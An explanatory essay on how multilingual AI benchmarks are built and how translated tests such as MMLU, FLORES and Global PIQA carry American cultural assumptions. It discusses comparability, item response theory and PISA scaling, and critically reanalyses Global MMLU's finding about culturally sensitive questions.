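# Cultural and Western-centric bias in multilingual benchmarks: what they miss about formality, values and topics, and what follows for claims of fairness

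## How multilingual benchmarks are made, and four ways in which culture enters language

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. A multilingual benchmark sets its tasks in several languages, so that developers can check whether a system that works well in English also works well in Korean or Swahili. The systems are mostly large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025) explains that most of these tests are multiple choice, where the model picks one of several options and its score is the share of items on which it picks the keyed answer, the one that the scoring rule counts as correct.

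Developers publish the results language by language. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 14 languages, and the company's o3 model scores 91.2 percent in Italian and 78.0 percent in Yoruba, a West African language. The difference between a system's best and worst language on one benchmark is its parity gap, here 13.2 points. Whether that gap measures how much worse the model serves Yoruba speakers than Italian speakers depends a good deal on how the Yoruba questions were produced.

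### Three ways to make a benchmark multilingual

The most direct way to make a multilingual benchmark is to translate an existing test, usually an English one. A frequent starting point is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and US history. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination and for the Graduate Record Examination, an admission test for graduate schools. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up to a house and sets off an explosive charge in the driveway. The model has to pick the rule that decides whether he can recover damages.

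OpenAI first translated MMLU into other languages by machine. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says these translations sometimes lost subtle information, which might lower scores, and sometimes kept names in English, which might raise them. For MMMLU, OpenAI's later version, professional translators translated MMLU into 14 languages. *Global MMLU* (2024) combines machine and human translation. It used Google Translate to translate the questions into 41 languages, paid professionals to correct the translations in four of them, relied on volunteers for others, and took ten languages from MMMLU. The professionals changed an average of 789 questions per language, which gives some idea of how much correction machine translation needs. *Global MMLU* is still used to test frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0 percent on it across 42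 languages.

FLORES, by contrast, tests translation itself. For *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), Goyal, Gao and colleagues had professionals translate 3,001 English sentences into 101 languages, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended the set to 204. The sentences come from Wikimedia sites (news, children's books and travel guides). Because every language has the same sentences, a researcher can test translation between any two of the languages by comparing a system's output with the human version.

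MMMLU and FLORES are both parallel benchmarks, with the same items in every language so that scores can be compared. The comparison is sound only if the translations are good, and using professional translators does not guarantee that. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker for each of four languages to check 50 FLORES sentences. The Japanese checker accepted 34 of them, and the checker for Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, accepted one. One judge and 50 sentences per language is weak evidence, and some of the rejections in other languages were over spelling. But strictness is unlikely to explain the Jinghpaw result, because the checker put 13 sentences in the most severe error class, for text unfit for use.

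In a locally written benchmark, speakers of each language write the items from scratch instead of translating them from English. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions about everyday practical knowledge, each with one right and one wrong solution. The organisers wanted questions that an average native speaker could answer, and encouraged questions about local food, objects, customs and folklore. The official set has 100 items for each of 136 language varieties, and about 60 percent of them depend on something culturally specific. Other teams collect local material instead of writing it. INCLUDE, which Barth and Rehm describe, draws on local exams in 44 languages. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 factual questions across 11 language groups, each with a single answer that can be confirmed in local sources.

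This approach doesn't allow direct comparison between languages. If a model scores lower on a hundred Tamil questions than on a hundred different Azerbaijani ones, the reason may only be that the Tamil writers wrote harder questions. Although *Global PIQA* is built around local writing, it therefore adds a second part for comparing languages, with 103 questions written in English, kept as free of local detail as possible, and translated into 131 language varieties.

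Rewriting for a locale lies between these two. A locale is a language as used in a particular place, such as Chinese in Singapore. The developers keep the English item as a template and replace the details that don't fit the locale. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, did this for a test of AI agents, which search the web and use other tools to complete tasks. One item is about returning bottles for money on a road trip. The machine-translated Korean version still had American highways and imperial units. The rewritten version has Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling reward, and its date was moved to a time when that reward existed. Where a target country had no equivalent, the team kept the American setting.

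In some fields, the scoring criteria have to change as well. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts a test of medical conversations to Japan, changing insurance cover, drug names and doses, laboratory units and vaccination schedules. It also changes the grading criteria, because a good reply in Japan tells people to call 119 in an emergency. *Cultivar* (2026) rewrites FLORES sentences more lightly. A language model proposes a local version, and a person who has lived in the place accepts it, edits it or restores the original. The instructions are to preserve the sentence structure where possible, so that the old and new versions stay comparable. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions, has both a machine-translated and a culturally rewritten version for five of its 30 languages, so researchers can compare the two methods directly.

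How a benchmark is translated can change scores considerably. On the machine-translated Korean tasks of Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 33.3 percent of the time. After the tasks were revised, it succeeded 62.4 percent of the time, close to its 66.7 percent in English. Not all of that gain came from fixing cultural problems. Many of the repairs were to plain translation errors, such as an Arabic answer key in which the country code CUB, for Cuba, had become the word for a lion cub. Revision changed whether the model's answer was marked correct in 67.9 percent of cases where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between the question and the answer key, and in roughly half of cases where they had flagged a cultural problem, though many items had several problems. All three researchers work for LILT, a translation company with a commercial interest in the finding that cheap translation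 is not enough.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain non-English benchmarks and found that 61.4 percent used no translation. *Global PIQA*, however, describes nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks as translations of English datasets. Both can be true, because a benchmark for one language doesn't need translation, and a count of papers gives it the same weight as a test in 40 languages that every large developer reports.

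Wu and colleagues also tested which kind of benchmark agrees better with people's judgement. They ranked 30 models by their Chinese scores and compared the order with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the votes, where 1 would mean an identical order. Machine-translated MMLU had 0.47, and *Global MMLU* 0.49. This is weaker evidence against translation than the paper claims, because it covers only one language and one local test, and a translated set of mathematics problems had a higher correlation than all three, at 0.86. More likely, translation does little damage to questions on subjects that are the same everywhere, and more to those on subjects that change from place to place.

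### Four ways in which culture enters language

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) divides what varies across cultures into four parts: linguistic form and style, common ground, aboutness, and objectives or values. NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software for human language.

Linguistic form and style is how people say something. A Polish speaker can use an imperative to offer help politely. In English the same form sounds rude, so a speaker would normally ask a question. A translator who keeps the imperative translates every word correctly but turns a polite offer into an order. Form and style also includes register, a variety of a language tied to a kind of situation or relationship, such as formal or familiar speech.

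Common ground is the knowledge that members of a community assume they share. It consists of concepts and common sense. Concepts don't always match between languages. To translate the Danish word *kop* into English, a translator has to choose between "cup" and "mug", which may be impossible without seeing the object. Sometimes the concept is missing. The Jinghpaw checker who worked with Taguchi and colleagues pointed out that the language has no native word for spring, because the region where people speak it does not have four seasons. As an example of common sense, Hershcovich and colleagues cite an item from an English dataset in which a person with four children is more likely than a childless one to go trick-or-treating. This inference is easy for anybody who grew up with Halloween, but impossible to work out without knowing the custom.

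Aboutness concerns which subjects people care to talk and ask about. Researchers often use beer reviews to test sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Even a flawless translation of a beer review for a community that drinks no beer will test performance on a subject its members have no use for. This problem is harder to notice than a clumsy sentence because the translated item contains no errors.

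Objectives and values are what people consider good and worth pursuing. A drink with dinner is ordinary in some cultures, while others prohibit alcohol on religious grounds. A question about whether a host should offer wine therefore calls for a normative judgement (one about what is right, proper or acceptable), and marking only one answer correct favours some cultures' norms over others'. Hershcovich and colleagues also include researchers' own goals under this heading. For instance, brevity counts as the main merit of an automatic summary because a research community decided that it should. They do not resolve the conflict between respecting a culture's norms and correcting those that harm some of its members.

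The four categories overlap, and the paper acknowledges that they "may be difficult to tease apart". For example, beer appears under aboutness as an irrelevant subject and under values as an offensive one. Japanese levels of formality are a matter of style but also reflect a social hierarchy. The framework comes from a survey of earlier research. No experiment established that there are exactly four categories, and the paper does not present the list as complete. Most work on multilingual systems has dealt with linguistic form, and within form mostly with grammar and vocabulary, so the list is a useful reminder of how much a correct translation can leave out.

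### Language, locale and culture

Benchmarks report results by language, and these are easily misread as results by culture. But several cultures can share a language, and similar cultures can use different ones. English has speakers in many countries with different norms and interests, and Hershcovich and colleagues reject the idea that it carries a single worldview. Spanish differs between Spain and Argentina even in its grammar. The Nordic countries, by contrast, have several languages but a comparatively homogeneous culture. A test that treated Danish and Swedish as two cultures and all of Spanish as one would misrepresent both.

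Some benchmarks now use locale, which is a finer unit than language. *Global PIQA* adds a region code where its writers worked in a particular dialect, so Brazilian Portuguese has its own label. This is one reason its 136 varieties come from only 113 languages. *Cultivar* requires its annotators to have lived in the locale and to know the language. By contrast, the table in OpenAI's model card has one row each for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

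Even within a locale, culture varies with age, class, religion and ethnicity. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a continuum from treating each person separately to treating all Spanish speakers as one group, and any benchmark has to choose a point on it. A locale is a reasonable choice because a developer can define it and recruit people from it, but a score for Korean in South Korea is still an average over people who may disagree about the answers.

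### What "Western-centric" means

A test is "Western-centric" here if its content, norms or priorities come from North America and Western Europe and are treated as general. An exam in American law is fine as a test of American law, but it becomes Western-centric when someone translates it into Swahili and reports the result as a measure of how well a model understands law in general, or Swahili. For this reason, *Global MMLU* used annotators to mark which MMLU questions depend on cultural knowledge.

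The word "Western" does not imply that every Western speaker shares the content or the norms. Hershcovich and colleagues cite research finding that the directness normal among Germans can offend in English, though both languages are Western. Barth and Rehm, who write only about European languages, object to MMLU because its questions rely on American history and religion and so mean little as a test for Europeans. "American" is therefore the more exact word in many cases, and the better one where the evidence concerns only the United States.

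## Comparability: why asking everyone the same question removes cultural differences

Developers translate one set of questions into many languages because they want to compare the scores. This choice also limits what the questions can be about, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. To compare scores across languages, a benchmark needs the same items in every language.
2. An item that is the same in every language needs one keyed answer that is correct in every language.
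3. On culture-specific matters, the correct answer differs from place to place, or the thing in question exists only in some places.

A parallel benchmark therefore has to either leave out culture-specific topics or grade answers in every language by what is correct where its authors live. The three premises describe most translated benchmarks well, but none is strictly true, and each exception suggests a different way to build a test.

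### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a team in the United States wants to test everyday knowledge across several countries, and 100 questions would be worth asking. Sixty have the same answer everywhere, such as what happens to an ice cube in a warm room. Another 25 make sense everywhere but have answers that vary by country, such as which number to call for an ambulance. Each of the last 15 makes sense in only one country, which is never the United States, such as a question about the order of events at a festival celebrated only there.

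How many of the 100 end up in the test depends on the team's rules. If translators in every country must agree that the keyed answer is correct, only the 60 remain. If the team keeps the American answer even when translators disagree, 85 remain, but 25 of them use the American answer as the key in every country. A model that tells a Japanese user to call 911 then gets the point, while one that correctly says 119 does not. The other 15 are missing under both rules, because all items start in English and nobody on the team would think of writing them.

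| Rule | Items in the test | The 25 with varying answers | The 15 from one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators must agree on the answer | 60 | Dropped | Never written |
| The American answer stays | 85 | Marked by the American answer | Never written |
| Each country supplies its own answer | 85 | Marked by the local answer | Never written |
| Each country writes its own items | Different in each country | Marked by the local answer | Possible, in that country's test |

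Suppose two models are tested in Japanese. The first gives American answers to everybody, and the second gives the right answers for each country. Suppose also that the Japanese answer differs from the American one on 20 of the 25 questions. Both models score 100 percent on the 60-item test, so it can't distinguish them. On the 85-item test with American answers, the first model still scores 100 percent, but the second gets 65 out of 85, or 76 percent. The second model therefore has a parity gap of 24 points between English and Japanese, while the first has none. For comparing these models, keeping the 25 questions with American answers is worse than dropping them.

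The part of *Global PIQA* designed for comparing languages went through a similar process. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions, and native speakers of each language then corrected machine translations and checked that the answers were still correct. *Global PIQA* dropped six questions from every language because either the English or the translations were ambiguous. One of the six depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, and at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Two more questions were dropped from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, because it has no words for north, south, east and west.

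Losing only six out of 109 doesn't show that the method loses little, because the writers had already avoided culture-specific subjects before translators saw the questions. In terms of the invented example, they started from something close to the 60.

### What psychologists mean by a comparable score

Cross-cultural psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. They describe it with the terms "etic" and "emic", which the linguist Kenneth Pike coined in the 1950s from "phonetic" and "phonemic". An etic description applies the same categories to every culture from the outside, while an emic description uses the distinctions that members of a culture make themselves. For example, an etic study of politeness might count how often people say "please" in 20 languages. An emic study of one of those languages would begin with what its speakers notice when someone is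 rude, which may have nothing to do with "please". Most translated benchmarks are etic in a rather weak sense, which psychologists call an imposed etic, because their categories come from one culture and not from a comparison of many.

A test has measurement equivalence when it measures the same construct (the ability or quality it is meant to measure) on the same scale in every group. In *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, Van de Vijver separates three levels of equivalence. Construct equivalence means that the test measures the same thing in each culture. It fails for filial piety, for example, if being a good son or daughter includes supporting one's parents in old age in one country but not in another. Measurement-unit equivalence, or metric equivalence, means that a difference of one point is the same size in every group, although the zero may be in different places. A rise of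 ten degrees is the same in Celsius and Kelvin, for instance, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each scale. Scalar equivalence means that both the unit and the zero are the same.

A parity gap is a difference between scores from two languages, so interpreting it requires scalar equivalence. Translating the items does not guarantee this, because a translated item can be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is supposed to measure, for instance because the translator chose a rare word.

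An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Statisticians detect DIF with item response theory, which gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, which falls to 27 percent if the item is one unit (a logit) harder. In this model, an item has DIF if its b differs between two groups once both are on the same ability scale.

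In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this to AI benchmarks, with language models as the test takers. They gave *Global MMLU* in seven languages to 103 models, and MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems, in 11 languages to 102 models. To line up each language with English, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then checked whether the remaining items were still harder or easier than in English. On average, 48.3 percent of the MGSM items and 31.8 percent of the *Global MMLU* items had shifted significantly. In Swahili, the figures were 63 percent for MGSM and 69 percent for *Global MMLU*. For a model that would otherwise have had an even chance of answering one of the significantly shifted items correctly, the shift changed that chance by about 38 percentage points.

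Most of these large shifts are probably not cultural. Arithmetic has the same answers everywhere, yet the mathematics test had the higher share of shifted items. Translation errors and patchy training data in some languages are more likely causes. *Global MMLU* does show a weaker sign of culture, because the order of difficulty was somewhat more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and social science (0.65 against 0.56, where 1 is an identical order). All the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The strongest models get nearly all of *Global MMLU* right, so they have less room for shifts of this size.

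This method would also miss one kind of cultural error. Suppose Japanese teenagers took a test that marked 911 as the correct answer. Nearly all of them, including the best students, would answer 119, and the item would stand out. A language model that has learned mostly from American text may answer 911 in both Japanese and English. The item is then equally difficult in both languages, so the analysis does not flag it. DIF analysis can show that models' behaviour changes between languages, but someone local still has to check the answer key.

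### Tests that share only some of their items

School testing offers the best evidence that items need not all be the same for results to be comparable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. According to the OECD, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. PISA reports the countries' results on one scale even though not every item works the same way in every country.

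The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, an annex to the 2022 results, explains that the statisticians treat each combination of country and language as a group. Most items have the same difficulty value in all groups, and these common items put the groups on the same scale. If an item behaves differently in one group, the statisticians estimate a separate difficulty for it there. The students' answers to it still help to measure their own group more precisely, but the item no longer contributes to comparisons with other groups. In the rare cases where even a separate difficulty does not fit, they drop the group's answers to that item.

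In 115 of 125 groups, more than 85 percent of the mathematics items kept the common difficulty. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 items needed their own values and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale. Agreement is generally high partly because national experts reviewed the items during development and influenced which ones were kept. It therefore shows that the final set of items is fairly comparable, but not how much of what 15-year-olds know would pass the same selection.

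Experts disagree about this treatment. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *Some thoughts on analytical choices in the scaling model for test scores*, object that it compares each pair of countries on a different set of items. If one item has a separate difficulty in Japan and another has one in Brazil, France is compared with Japan on different items than with Brazil. They also argue that statistics can't show whether an unusual item is unfair. A mistranslated item should be removed, but an item may be easier in Japan because Japanese schools teach the topic well, which is a real strength that the comparison should include. Ercikan, Por and Guo, in an OECD chapter on comparability, likewise list opportunities to learn among the factors that affect how students understand an item.

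PISA has allowed items to have separate difficulties in different countries only since 2015. Before that, its statisticians ignored such differences unless they could trace them to a technical problem such as a translation error. Robitzsch and Lüdtke prefer the earlier approach, with an extra margin of error for the choice of items. In the simplest model, this margin is the standard deviation of an item's country-specific shifts divided by the square root of the number of items. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, 25 items give a margin of 0.1 logits, and 100 items give 0.05. The calculation assumes that the shifts average out to zero, which may be reasonable for a test that many countries have reviewed. It is much less reasonable for a benchmark translated from English, where frozen answers would all tend to lower the scores of models that answer correctly for other countries. Adding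 more such items would shrink the calculated margin of error without reducing this bias.

Studies also disagree about how much this affects the rankings. Kreiner and Christensen (2013), in *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness*, reanalysed the 2006 PISA reading data, found very strong evidence of DIF, and concluded that the published country rankings were not robust. *Monitoring Countries in a Changing World* presents a method that allows a different statistical model in each country. It fits PISA's reading data better than the official method but produces nearly identical league tables. This is reassuring about the choice of statistical model but less so about the choice of items, because the method starts by defining the construct as a large set of items, and changing the model cannot add questions that were never written.

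A multilingual AI benchmark could copy the PISA design. In the invented example, the 60 shared questions would serve as anchors and each country would add its own. Countries could then be compared as long as enough of the questions were the same. But the shared and local questions would have to measure the same ability. A model may know all about ice cubes and nothing about festivals, in which case a scale built on questions about ice cubes would not reliably predict how it does on questions about festivals.

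Test designers can sometimes do without shared items if the same people take both tests. The same language model can take every test, but this may not make the results comparable, because its ability in Korean may differ from its ability in English, and that difference is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Dhar and colleagues similarly note that classical differential item functioning (DIF) requires groups of equal ability, a condition that is hard to define when the language itself changes how well a model performs.

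Another approach is to drop questions and measure how well a model predicts ordinary text in each language. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares six such measures on 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages using translations of the same material. Five of the measures mostly reflected technical matters, such as how many characters or bytes a language needs, or how the software cuts its words into tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. In a larger multilingual model that had seen little Russian, Russian scored best of four languages on the measures that average over tokens, because the software had cut the unfamiliar script into many small pieces. The one measure that held up adds up the model's prediction error over a whole sentence. It still requires shared content, because it only works if the sentences mean the same thing in every language.

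### One question with several correct answers

The premise that each item needs a single answer is easier to avoid. A team can keep the items parallel by asking the same question everywhere, but set the correct answer for each locale, so that 119 is correct in Japan and 112 in Germany. This restores the 25 questions in the invented example whose answers vary, and a model no longer gains by giving everyone the American answer.

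The scores are not automatically comparable, because the question may be harder for some places than for others. The American number appears in far more online text than a small country's number. But if the aim is to find out how well a model serves people in that country, the test should measure this difficulty, just as it should measure the Japanese students' better schooling. The practical drawback is that someone in each locale has to supply and check the answers. *Global PIQA* comes near to this design in one respect, since one of its criteria for calling a question culture-specific is that the correct answer probably varies by region. But its contributors wrote those questions for their own language and did not collect the corresponding answers from everyone else.

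A strictly parallel benchmark can still include cultural facts if its questions name the country. "Which number do you call for an ambulance in Japan?" has the same answer in every language, and a benchmark could contain thousands of such questions about Japanese law, food and manners. This is a serious objection to the argument as it stands. But a parallel benchmark can't test the default, meaning what a system assumes when the user doesn't mention a country. Somebody in Osaka with an injured child will ask which number to call without mentioning Japan, and a model could know every fact about Japan and still give the wrong number.

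The last premise separates the culture-specific from the universal too sharply. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that some common sense is nearly the same everywhere because all people have bodies and live on earth. Dropping a glass of juice on a hard floor makes a mess in any country, and a crying baby may be hungry. Social and moral common sense varies more, for instance on how and why people marry, but even there countries often agree in part. Most people anywhere would probably accept that a guest should show the host respect, but disagree about whether that means finishing the food or leaving some.

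A test writer can therefore keep a cultural subject in the test by asking about it in general terms, but this makes the question easier and less useful, because a user who wants advice on a dinner invitation already knows that respect is a good thing. Two countries can also favor the same answer even though many people within one of them disagree with it. If 95 percent of people in one country and 55 percent in another choose the same answer to a question about manners, translators from both countries may well accept it as correct. The question would then count among the 60 shared questions, although almost half of the people in the second country would get it wrong.

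Sometimes a language or country lacks the thing being tested, and then neither a local answer key nor a more general question helps. *Apples to Apples?* gives an example from grammar. Tests of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects are useful in many languages, but Chinese and Tagalog verbs don't change with the subject, so there is nothing to test and a perfect score would be meaningless. In Swahili, the verb has to match one of about ten noun classes. The 15 one-country questions in the invented example have the same problem, and the only way to include them is to ask different questions in different places.

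### Benchmarks that give up direct comparison

Most multilingual testing still sacrifices cultural content for comparability. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets. They counted each language in each dataset once and found that 56 percent were translated from English, 36 percent were written in the language itself, and 8 percent were partly adapted. Wu and colleagues found a smaller share of translations, but they counted papers rather than languages.

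Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that the benchmarks with the most cultural content tend to cover the fewest languages. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of material written locally, because teams made datasets for African languages from scratch, while Europe and East Asia relied most on translation. Some designs, such as *Cultivar*, compromise by varying the content of a sentence but keeping its structure. Others give up direct comparison between languages.

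In an early example, *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues at Google (2020) collected 204,000 pairs of questions and answers in 11 languages without translating anything. They showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write a question that they wanted answered and that the text did not answer. The question could be about a different topic. Someone shown the start of an article about apples, for instance, might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then used Google Search to find a Wikipedia article in the same language, and other workers marked the passage that contained the answer, if there was one.

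TyDi QA avoids translation for two reasons. Translated text tends to keep the word order of the original and to be more formal than what people write for themselves, so a translated test makes other languages look more like English than they are. Translated questions are also about whatever interested the English speakers who wrote them. One of the Bengali questions in TyDi QA asks what sapodilla tastes like, a fruit unlikely to come up in an English collection. MultiLoKo, a later benchmark, also uses questions about local subjects.

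The drawback is that every language has its own test. Depending on the language, between 46 and 82 percent of the questions have no answer in the article paired with them. This is realistic, since people who search for something often don't find it, but the mixture of tasks then differs between languages. A higher score in Finnish than in Telugu could reflect the system, the questions, or how much Wikipedia covers in each language.

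*Global PIQA* tries to get both kinds of information with its two parts. On the parallel part, Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the comparison (one that anyone can download), averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and 60.5 percent in sub-Saharan African languages. The best closed model still had a 68-point gap between its best and worst language. Because the questions are the same in every language, with translations that native speakers corrected, these results are good evidence that models handle simple physical reasoning much worse in some languages.

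Scores on the two parts are harder to compare with each other because guessing yields 25 percent on the parallel part, where questions have four options, and 50 percent on the local part, where they have two. Gemma 4 31B averaged 82.4 percent on the parallel part and 84.9 percent on the local one, which makes the local questions look slightly easier. A standard correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the difference between 100 and the guessing rate. After this correction, the averages are 77 and 70 percent, and the local questions look harder. The correction also changes the results for individual languages. The table shows the best score that any model reached in each of six African languages, before and after the correction.

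| Language | Parallel part | Local part | Parallel, corrected | Local, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33 | 65 | 11 | 30 |
| Idoma | 37 | 75 | 16 | 50 |
| Isoko | 60 | 96 | 47 | 92 |
| Urhobo | 66 | 89 | 55 | 78 |
| Lingala | 92 | 72 | 89 | 44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 | 76 | 93 | 52 |

The results for Lingala and Plateau Malagasy fit the idea that a model can know a language well but its speakers' culture poorly. *Global PIQA* interprets them this way, and correcting for guessing roughly doubles the drop. But the same interpretation of the Isoko scores would mean that the best model knows Isoko culture almost perfectly and has trouble with the language, which is hard to believe. More likely, the Isoko contributors wrote easy questions, or the translated ones are still awkward. If uneven difficulty can produce such a large difference for Isoko, it could also explain at least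 part of the opposite difference for Lingala and Plateau Malagasy. The organisers warn that the local part varies substantially in difficulty across languages.

In the local part, 60 percent of the questions are culture-specific, but this is also not an estimate of how much everyday knowledge is local. The organisers asked for culture-specific questions, and when a language had more than 100 questions, they picked the culture-specific ones first.

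OpenAI went further in the same direction with a benchmark for India, described in *Introducing IndQA* (2025). For this benchmark, 261 Indian experts, among them journalists, linguists, artists and a chess grandmaster, wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, law, literature and religion, and none are multiple choice. For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item, and another model checks responses against the list. This is another way to avoid needing a single keyed answer, since two quite different responses can both earn full marks. But it relies on the grading model to grade answers correctly in, say, Odia.

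OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages. The company uses the benchmark to track progress over time within a family of models, which only requires the questions in each language to stay the same across models.

The way OpenAI selected the questions makes comparisons harder still. It tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of them failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it also concentrates the test on the weak points of OpenAI's models, which the company acknowledges could put them at a disadvantage against other developers' models.

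The filter also affects comparisons between languages. Suppose OpenAI's models failed 20 percent of the candidate questions in Hindi and 60 percent in Odia. After filtering, only questions that the models mostly failed remain in each language, so the models start near the bottom in both and the gap disappears. The remaining Hindi questions may even be harder, because the filter removed the easier ones but kept many fairly easy Odia questions. A later model could then score higher in Odia than in Hindi while serving Hindi speakers better.

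## Western knowledge that translated questions take for granted

A question translated clearly into Swahili can still depend on facts that people mostly learn in American schools. The *Global MMLU* team, led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, measured how common such questions are in MMLU. Its 200 annotators, some paid professionals and some volunteers, read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three people read each question and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A label counted if at least half of the readers chose it. The team called questions with any of these labels "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic".

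### How much of MMLU depends on one place

The annotators found 792 sensitive questions, or 28 percent of the sample. More than four fifths of these came from the humanities and social sciences.

| Subject group | Questions read | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
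| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |

Western culture accounted for 86.5 percent of the culture labels, followed by South Asian culture with 4.0 percent. African culture had 1.1 percent. North America accounted for 64.5 percent of the region labels and Europe for 20.4 percent. "Western" mostly meant American, since 73.9 percent of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States and 8 percent required knowledge of the United Kingdom.

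The 28 percent in *Global MMLU* includes questions about India, Iraq and everywhere else, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share of questions that require knowledge of Western cultures. Combining the paper's figures gives somewhat under a quarter of the sample for Western culture, North America and Europe together. Of the sensitive questions, 54.7 percent had only a region label, which can cover natural landmarks as well as laws. The sample takes 50 questions from every subject, although some MMLU subjects are much larger than others, so 28 percent is an average over subjects and not the exact share in the full test.

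Annotators agreed well on most subjects but disagreed on six, including high-school US history, perhaps because some regarded American history as general knowledge. They disagreed most about Moral Scenarios, whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

### Whether the sensitive questions change the rankings

The team then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each of its two parts. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models ranked differently than on the whole sample, moving 3.7 positions in total. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models ranked differently, moving 7.3 positions in total. *Global MMLU* concludes that cultural content distorts rankings based on translated MMLU.

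However, the comparison would probably produce such a difference even if culture had no effect, partly because the sensitive part is smaller and its scores are therefore noisier. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 60 percent right, this is 1.7 points on 792 questions and 1.1 points on 2,058. Models of similar ability change rank more often when scores are noisier.

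The agnostic questions also make up 72 percent of the sample that both parts are compared with. If model A leads model B by a points on the agnostic questions and by s points on the sensitive ones, its lead on the whole sample is 0.72a + 0.28s. This is 2.6 times as far from the sensitive lead as from the agnostic lead. If a is 2 and s is −1, for example, model A leads by 1.16 points on the whole sample even though it trails by 1 point on the sensitive questions.

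The same arithmetic applies to any division into parts of these sizes, including a random one. Positions don't move exactly in proportion to leads, but 7.3 is only about twice 3.7, so the design alone might produce a contrast this large. A fairer test would randomly divide the sample into 792 and 2,058 questions many times and count the rank changes each time. If the annotators' labels produced many more changes than the random divisions, the labels would matter.

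Even then, the drop on culturally sensitive questions might come from their subjects rather than their cultural content. Science, technology and mathematics make up 45 percent of the agnostic questions and 3 percent of the sensitive ones, while the humanities make up 10 percent and 56 percent, respectively. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at history will therefore score lower on the sensitive questions.

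The team also made a smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions in each of 15 languages, which avoids comparing sets of different sizes. Models change rank on the agnostic half as well. In Arabic, two of the seven models tested changed rank on each half, and in Italian, Cohere's Command R+ fell three places on the agnostic half. *Global MMLU* still reports more movement on the sensitive half, particularly in languages with little training text. But with only 200 questions, the standard error of a 60 percent score is 3.5 points, which is too large to establish whether the sensitive questions really change the rankings more.

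On the full sample, models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones (66.8 against 61.6 percent for large open-weight models, and 54.8 against 51.3 percent for small ones). The likely reason is the mix of subjects, since the models did better in the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine. On the Lite version, models scored lower on the sensitive questions. Including equal numbers of both kinds of question cannot change the average score for either kind, so the reversal must come from which questions the team selected, or from the smaller set of models and languages. Neither result shows whether cultural content makes a question harder.

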